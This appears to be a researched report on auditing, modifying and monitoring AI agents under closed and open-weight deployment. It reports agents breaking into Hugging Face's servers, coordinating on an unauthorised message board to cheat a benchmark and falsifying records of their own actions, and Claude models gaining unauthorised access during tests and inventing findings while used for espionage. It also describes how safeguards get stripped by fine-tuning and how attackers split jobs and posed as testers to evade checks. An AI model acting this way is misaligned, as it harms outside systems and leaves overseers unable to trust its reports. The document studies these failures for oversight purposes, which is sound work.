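CAISI ran the model in a simple agent harness that comes with Inspect, a testing framework. Its hijacking result applies to the model in that harness, and could change with a harness that marks outside text as untrusted or one that gives the model more tools. Even a small change to the setup can affect results. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers.

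An auditor who has the weights still needs the training data to trace a planted behaviour to its source or to check whether the developer had the right to use particular material.

Weights also do not record what a model has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An auditor with only the model's weights would learn nothing about that mistake, because it was in the testing set-up.

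Anthropic found three of the cases by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August 2026 while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic found the fourth case among them, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The audit was useful before METR had read anything, because preparing for it led Anthropic to search again.

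### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is one of the most detailed outside studies of what closed agents did inside a company.

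The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Querying OpenAI's public products could not have revealed any of this.

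Company records also have weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

An auditor who receives records from a company also has to ask what is missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some from the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

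OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering events up to 13 July. The agreement left out the agents' earlier unauthorised message boards, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations of such incidents to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

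The public also saw less than OpenAI did. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR took no payment for the analysis, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

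### Three reviews of one risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part on models that act against their developer's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning but not its models or logs.

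The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because they had much confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. But it had withheld from the public report some examples that led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

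In November METR published two more assessments, this time with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could accelerate AI research beyond what people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

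METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

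The October reviewers had seen little but could publish everything they wrote, whereas METR had seen a great deal in November and readers had to take much of it on trust. Some of this reliance on trust is unavoidable, because a company will show outsiders confidential information only if they don't disclose it. CAISI's audit of GLM-5.2 is much shallower than METR's work at Anthropic, but a sceptical reader with enough computing power can test the same model.

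### Models that never leave the company

An internal OpenAI model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's larger set, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 122. METR couldn't query the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances.

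Internal models are the hardest part of closed development for outsiders to inspect. Outsiders can query a product as customers, but they may not even know that a model used only by employees exists. Companies have become a little more open. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

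Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors need its consent to see any unreleased models, just as they do at OpenAI. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had released it, but the download contains no information about whatever else Z.ai was testing at the time.

### Auditors who need an invitation

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how delicate such consent can be. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter of protest on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

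OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no further details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was Korbak's communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

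Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that lets auditors in needs rules about what its staff may share, and breaking them could justify dismissal. But METR's August investigation relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how they had put the data together, and METR could ask for more records only if it had some idea that they existed. Employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell an auditor less, even if OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases.

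A week after the letter, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more regular arrangement, in which a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety and wants outsiders to know nearly as much as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. It also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

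An auditor with standing access depends less on which employees are willing to talk, but still depends on the company to continue that access. Casper and colleagues looked for firmer arrangements in older kinds of inspection, such as financial auditing, where contracts set out what auditors must keep confidential and US law requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest. For AI, they suggested a procedure in which a developer could object to a particular request from an auditor and have someone else decide. Such a procedure might have settled what OpenAI's staff could send to METR before anyone lost a job over it.

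### Six audit questions under the four deployment forms

The table shows what an auditor needs in order to answer six questions about an agent already in use. As before, a firm using a third-party-hosted model is assumed to run an open harness on its own machine.

| Audit question | Vendor-controlled agent | Open harness on a closed model | Third-party-hosted open model | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
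| How does the agent respond to a given task? | An account; the vendor may change the agent later | An account with the model's vendor, which may change the model later | An account with the host; results may not apply to other hosts | The same weights, harness and settings; anyone with the hardware can repeat the test |
| What can the model do without system-level safeguards? | Vendor's consent | Model vendor's consent | Downloaded weights | Downloaded weights |
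| What happens inside the model? | Vendor's consent | Model vendor's consent | Downloaded weights, plus the host's word that it serves the same ones | Downloaded weights |
| What can the agent do without a person's approval? | Vendor's consent to read the code; otherwise trial and error | Public code and the deployer's settings | Public code and the deployer's settings | Public code and the deployer's settings |
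| What did the developer train the model on, and what did its own tests find? | Developer's records | Developer's records | Developer's records, unless it published them | Developer's records, unless it published them |
| What has the agent done in real use? | Vendor's logs, or the part the deployer can see | Deployer's logs of actions; model vendor's logs of requests | Deployer's logs of actions; host's logs of requests | Deployer's logs, if it kept any |

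## Modification: which safeguards survive when users can change the system

An audit describes an agent as it was when the auditors tested it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but that finding applies only to the weights Z.ai published, which anyone can download and change. Many people change a model to make it more useful or more careful. Some strip out safeguards or add harmful abilities, which researchers call tampering. A developer that wants users to adapt its model without tampering with it needs safeguards that they can't easily remove.

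### Four places to change an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, the permissions in its harness, the filters around its model, and the model's weights. The firm with the invoice agent could change any of these. It could lower the €2,000 limit in the instructions, although the model may not always follow them. It could add a rule to the harness that holds every payment to a new account, or add a filter, often a small separate model, that scans incoming email for hidden commands. It could also fine-tune the main model on its past invoices.

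The table shows who can make each change.

| Form | Instructions | Harness permissions | External filters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-controlled agent | Vendor; deployer can add its own | Vendor; deployer within the settings | Vendor | Vendor; deployer only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one |
| Open harness on a closed model | Deployer | Deployer | Model vendor; deployer can add others | Model vendor; deployer only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one |
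| Third-party-hosted open model | Deployer | Deployer | Host; deployer can add others | Host, on the copy it serves; anyone, on their own copy |
| Self-hosted agent | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The effect of these powers on safety depends on whom a safeguard protects. The rule about new accounts protects the firm from fraudsters, so the firm has no reason to remove it. A model's refusal to write malware protects other people from the user. Publishing a model's weights puts safeguards like that refusal at risk, because the users they are meant to stop can switch them off.

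### Why filters and refusals fall away

On a vendor's servers, every request goes through the vendor's filters, and the vendor can close the account of a customer who keeps trying to get round them. A filter that comes with downloaded weights is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling such filters trivial. A third party that hosts an open-weight model can keep filters in place for its own customers, but anyone with enough hardware can leave and run the model without them.

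Without the system-level safeguards, the only ones left are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals. These are weak because developers usually add them after the model has learned most of what it knows. That knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of words or parts of words. Refusal training uses far fewer examples. It changes how the model answers a dangerous question but mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so further training can bring the answers back.

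Researchers often measure the effort tampering takes in fine-tuning steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights in response to a batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps have been enough to undo standard safety training. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The price rises with the size of the model, so it is probably much higher for the largest open-weight models. An attacker also needs suitable examples, and it isn't clear how much of an obstacle that is.

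Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to pay to make one. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares one of these models, others can use it without knowing how to fine-tune one themselves.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, because it adjusts the weights that produce them and ordinary business examples don't train the model to keep refusing. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found vulnerabilities through closed developers' fine-tuning services, so the problem isn't confined to downloaded models. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, or merging it with another, can also make it less safe.

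If the invoice firm fine-tunes its model on past invoices, which are nearly all genuine and paid, the model might become less suspicious of new ones. For this firm, that is probably a more practical risk than the agent helping with malware. The firm also could no longer rely on CAISI's hijacking result for GLM-5.2 and would need to repeat the test on its own version.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

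Developers try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. Tampering can't uncover what the model never learned, so an attacker has to teach it the missing subject, which takes more data and training than removing a refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

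The most encouraging result comes from O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose work Casper and colleagues summarise. They passed the training data through several stages of filtering to remove material related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The resulting models knew significantly less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. One drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents. (O'Brien is the second author of the review, so its favourable account is not fully independent.)

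By contrast, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that the filtering they applied was ineffective with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, but developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to compare filters. They often don't make clear how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

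The two results are compatible, since filtering can work in some cases and fail in others. But a developer may not discover that its filter failed until after a long training run. It must then either repeat the training, which is expensive, or release a model that is less protected than planned.

In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering worked when researchers removed a whole field of science or engineering, but it worked poorly for niche scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A tendency is probably easier to restore than a missing field of knowledge because a model can learn how to respond from a few examples, but needs a great deal of text to learn a field.

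Agents can also get around filtering by looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A harness with a search tool could supply such documents. Filtering can still help, since experts are better than novices at finding and using technical material, and the same may be true of models. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, nobody had directly tested this with large models.

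### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the difficulty of removing hacking skill

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model and on a skill much closer to agents' usual work. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release the weights in November. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that the safeguards on the previous model, K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking in joint tests by CAISI and its British counterpart.

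During K3.1 Pro's training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release but kept the general coding tasks.

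It then compared this version with one that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent chose.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the earlier K3 33.3%. Filtering therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, and doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%.

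Filtering looks less effective when the new model is compared with its predecessor, K3. The new model scored 47.7 points higher than K3 with filtering and would have scored 57.2 points higher without it, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. These figures come from Moonshot's own test, but a company trying to look cautious would be unlikely to invent a score of 81%.

The reinforcement learning had included security tasks, so Maier is only partly right that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came along with broad coding data. The better evidence is that the score more than doubled from K3's even after Moonshot had removed the security data it had identified. This is probably both because the filter missed a lot and because a model that becomes much better at programming also becomes much better at breaking programs.

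There are good reasons to expect hacking skill to be harder to filter than knowledge of biological threats:

- Material on biological threats comes from a field that a filter can recognise by topic, and a model can lose most of it and still write software. A coding model that lost everything useful for hacking would be a poor programmer.
- Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. To fix a flaw, a programmer first has to find it and understand what it allows.
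- A coding agent can get much of what it needs from the program in front of it. It can read the source code, try something, see the error and try again, so it depends less on facts it memorised in training.

Moonshot also started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with further training, so it probably retained whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models on it. The Kimi result is therefore weak evidence about what filtering could do if a developer applied it to a coding model from the beginning.

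Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). The company also argued that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model with no hacking skill would be of little use for that.

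An independent test in December suggests that Moonshot met its aim, but by a smaller margin than the word "curbs" might imply. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. The institute, a British government body, calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. That is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's own test, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%. The results may differ because writing a single exploit and working through a whole network are different skills.

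### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model by training it further to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on everything else. Researchers call this unlearning. In a common form of tamper-resistant training, which has a related aim, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that a real attempt would take longer to succeed.

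Results depend a lot on who does the testing. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. The difference is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples, but outsiders have repeatedly broken these methods.

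One likely reason is that researchers have trained each model against a narrow range of attacks, which leaves it exposed to others. Stronger protection has tended to make a model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general. Casper and colleagues think more varied training might help, but that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply anyone can remove knowledge once a model has it. The thousands of steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtering look much better, but they were testing their own method, so that figure deserves some of the same caution.

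Unlearning has one advantage over filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning methods stopped a model from answering dangerous questions even when it had been given a document containing the answer, although fine-tuning removed this protection. Combining filtering with unlearning would block a user who only retrains the model or only supplies documents, but a determined user could undo the unlearning and then supply the documents. Casper and colleagues knew of no tamper-resistant defence against this combined attack.

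Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures so that they give wrong answers to users who ask about them. The false information doesn't reliably carry over to differently worded questions, and it can distort what the model knows about related subjects. Such errors could cause harm when people use the model for legitimate research.

### Testing a model after deliberate harmful fine-tuning

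Since no defence is permanent, a developer needs to know what its model could do without one. Its staff can test this before release by fine-tuning a copy for harmful purposes and measuring the result. The test does not protect anyone by itself, but the developer can still delay the release or keep the weights private in response.

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, although some of these described safety training after pretraining rather than filtering data before or during it. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after harmful fine-tuning, in the paper by Wallace and colleagues. Developers may have taken safety measures that they did not report.

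These tests are also hard to do well. Results vary with the training examples, the settings and the type of tampering, and a safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another. Testing every combination is impractical. The developer's staff may also be less skilled or less patient than later attackers, who can use methods invented after the model's release. A reassuring result is therefore a low estimate of what attackers could eventually make the model do.

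Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points through further training. A score of 81% suggests the model already has most of the skill, so restoring the rest may not be very hard.

### Capability from the harness

Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. A better harness can give it useful tools, keep track of a long task, and let it check its work and try again. In the Composio test that Zaninotto reported, the choice of harness changed one model's success rate by as much as 20 percentage points, though the test covered only a small set of tasks.

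The gap between the best open and closed models can be much smaller than that. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Maier points out that Moonshot took some competitors' scores from other sources and ran Kimi mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's closed harness. The open model therefore had help from a closed harness on at least some of the benchmarks.

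This suggests but doesn't prove that a good harness narrows the gap between open and closed models. Closed models benefit from a good harness too, so the gap narrows only if the open model gains more, or if its users had been running it in a worse harness. A fair test would run several open and closed models in the same set of harnesses, with enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck. Until someone does that, a firm choosing an agent would learn more from trying two harnesses on its own invoices than from comparing models on a leaderboard.

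Because the harness affects what a model can do, a model's abilities can grow after its release. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and repeated rounds of reasoning raised a model's performance well above what its developer had advertised. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simple harness, so the model's hacking scores may understate what it can do in a better one. A closed developer can tighten its filters as harnesses improve, but an open developer can't do that for copies other people already have.

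### Patches, added protections and repairs

Safeguards on closed models aren't reliable either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when the non-profit FAR.AI tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so a person who finds one can misuse a closed model without access to its weights.

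The main difference is that a closed model's vendor can block a jailbreak for every customer once it learns of it. But if nobody reports the jailbreak, or the vendor is slow to act, the closed model stays just as exposed, and its customers cannot fix it themselves.

People who run open models can make such fixes, and several developers publish tools to help them. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have also released safety models alongside their main ones. These tools don't stop malicious users, who won't install them, but they help deployers who want to make their own agents safer.

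The invoice firm is such a deployer. If its suppliers write in Estonian and the agent often misreads their dates, the firm can fine-tune an open-weight model on corrected examples. With a closed agent, it may have to wait for the vendor to decide that Estonian is worth supporting. The firm can also add a filter for forged letterheads to an open agent after one nearly gets through.

A firm without the skills to adapt a model can download a version that someone else has adapted. This saves work, but the firm also takes on that person's changes, including any that accidentally weakened the original safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through several hands in different countries, and that any of those people can plant harmful behaviour. Starting from the developer's original weights avoids the later changes, but the firm then has to adapt the model itself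 or pay someone it trusts to do it.

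## Monitoring: who sees what an agent does and can step in

People bypass the safeguards of both closed and open models, so someone has to detect it. A vendor can monitor agents that run on its own servers, but no outsider can monitor a self-hosted agent in the same way. Casper and colleagues count this loss of central monitoring among the main reasons the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage.

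### A fraudulent request, step by step

Suppose the fraudster who sent the forged invoice also has an agent. The fraudster asks it to find 300 small firms that buy from the same supplier, copy the supplier's invoice and email each firm a bill with a new account number. The agent is vendor-controlled, so the request goes to the vendor's servers.

The vendor first checks the account. The vendor has the customer's email address, internet address and usually a payment card, and can compare these with the details of people it has already banned. It could also ask for proof of identity, as banks do. A stolen card and a VPN, which hides a user's location, will often defeat the simpler checks.

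Next, a filter reads the request and any documents that come with it. It might stop a customer who asks for forged invoices, but it would probably let through one who disguises the same request as help updating "our" invoice template, because it can check only the text.

Once the agent starts work, the vendor can review the whole run, including the searches, the copied layout and the 300 almost identical emails. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks an action as it happens, without requiring the vendor to store anything. It works best for breaches of clear rules, such as a cap on emails, because the system has to decide immediately. Activity logs let investigators work out later what happened and who was responsible, but only if the vendor keeps them.

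The vendor can then slow the agent down, pause it until the customer confirms the task, or close the account. Closing the account stops a fraudster who opens another only if the vendor can link the two, for example through a shared card or repeated wording.

Finally, the vendor can warn the 300 firms or tell the police. It has the victims' addresses because the agent wrote to them, but it may never have had the fraudster's real name.

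The table shows what each step requires and what happens to it under the other three deployment forms.

| Step | What it requires | Open harness on a closed model | Third-party-hosted open model | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, payment and location details; records of banned users | Model vendor still does it | Host can do it; model developer can't | Disappears |
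| Input filter | Text of the request and attached material | Model vendor still runs it | Host can run one | Disappears unless the deployer runs one |
| Review of the run | Requests and tool results over time, linked across accounts | Model vendor sees what the harness sends to the model | Host sees what the harness sends to the model | Only the deployer can do it |
| Limit or ban | Evidence of abuse; a way to recognise the user again | Vendor can cut off the model; user can connect another | Host can ban the user, who can take the weights elsewhere | Disappears, though outside services can still refuse the agent |
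| Report to victims or police | Victims' names and, ideally, the user's | Model vendor can do it | Host can do it | Left to the deployer, the victims and outside services |

A vendor can still see much of what an agent does when its model runs in an open harness. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the relevant history of the task each time, and the vendor can read it. The vendor misses only what the harness does without calling the model. A third-party host receives the same history, but a company that competes mainly on price has less reason to pay investigators to read it.

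Customers often see less than vendors do. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in their index showed users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve gave customers no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when someone reached a usage limit. A firm using one of those twelve to pay invoices would depend heavily on the vendor or the bank to notice a problem.

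### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

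The hackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, so the model's training and checks on single requests were not enough to stop the attacks.

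Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain in the report how it turned these into a percentage. The estimate also measures effort rather than control, since people chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attack, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take.

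While hacking, Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers used to detect hacking. The account checks, the filters and the model's refusals had all failed at first, and the review of activity over time exposed the group only after some break-ins. Of these safeguards, that review requires the most information about customers.

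Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. The hackers' own software tracked each attack between sessions, and there was evidence that the hackers passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from a victim's network, so warning victims was at least as important as the bans.

The public report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that outsiders could use to check the story. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI. But the company admits that customers used its product for successful break-ins, which a company would not make up to attract business.

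### OpenAI's bans of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Both used ChatGPT mainly for writing, so the cases show how a vendor monitors accounts rather than an agent's actions.

The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries including Argentina and Bolivia. They also secretly ran a research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. In Peru, they posed as an education authority and told schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish article about one school event drew a public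 response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted.

The operators used AI for only a small part of this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

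AI was more useful to the Iranian group, which invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write to editors (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

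OpenAI learned a lot about the Russian campaign, including parts that involved no AI, because the operators used its model to write reports describing their work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped to get them caught. But the reports were unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against newspaper coverage. If the operators had written the reports themselves, or with a model on their own computer, OpenAI would have seen much less.

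OpenAI couldn't establish who was behind either campaign. It found possible but unconfirmed links between the Russian operators and Politology, a network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The Iranian group looked like a commercial firm working for hire. OpenAI passed information on both cases to the authorities.

The bans also came late. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement, and the latest from October 2026. Closing the accounts didn't remove what the group had already published. Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, but posts by another invented journalist were still in the community section of Daily Kos when NPR reported the story.

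Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. These operations and Anthropic's case show that vendors sometimes catch serious misuse that the developer of a downloaded model could not have seen. They don't show what share of misuse vendors catch, because nobody knows how much vendors miss.

### Where vendor monitoring falls short

False alarms are hard to avoid when few customers are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and its monitor flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A vendor that closes accounts automatically could therefore harm many more honest customers than criminals. Security testers are particularly likely to be wrongly flagged, because the hackers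 told Claude they were doing the same kind of work. Chan and colleagues suggest that users should be able to request human review of any action against their agent.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. The invoice firm's vendor can read what the firm's suppliers charge, and monitoring an agent that handles someone's mail, shopping and calendar reveals most of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that vendors or governments could abuse this access for surveillance. They suggest giving investigators no more detail than necessary, starting with aggregate statistics and naming a user only for a compelling reason.

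According to *Visibility into AI Agents*, by early 2024 some cloud companies offered certain business customers more privacy by checking for abuse in real time without storing logs, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. This protects trade secrets, but it would make an investigation like Anthropic's much harder, because that investigation depended on connecting requests from many sessions over several days.

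A banned user can also switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users were increasingly combining several models. In one case, a probably Russian operation that OpenAI had disrupted before returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) cites investigators who found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. A vendor sees only the part of such work done with its own models, and sharing information with competitors helps only while the user stays with companies that monitor.

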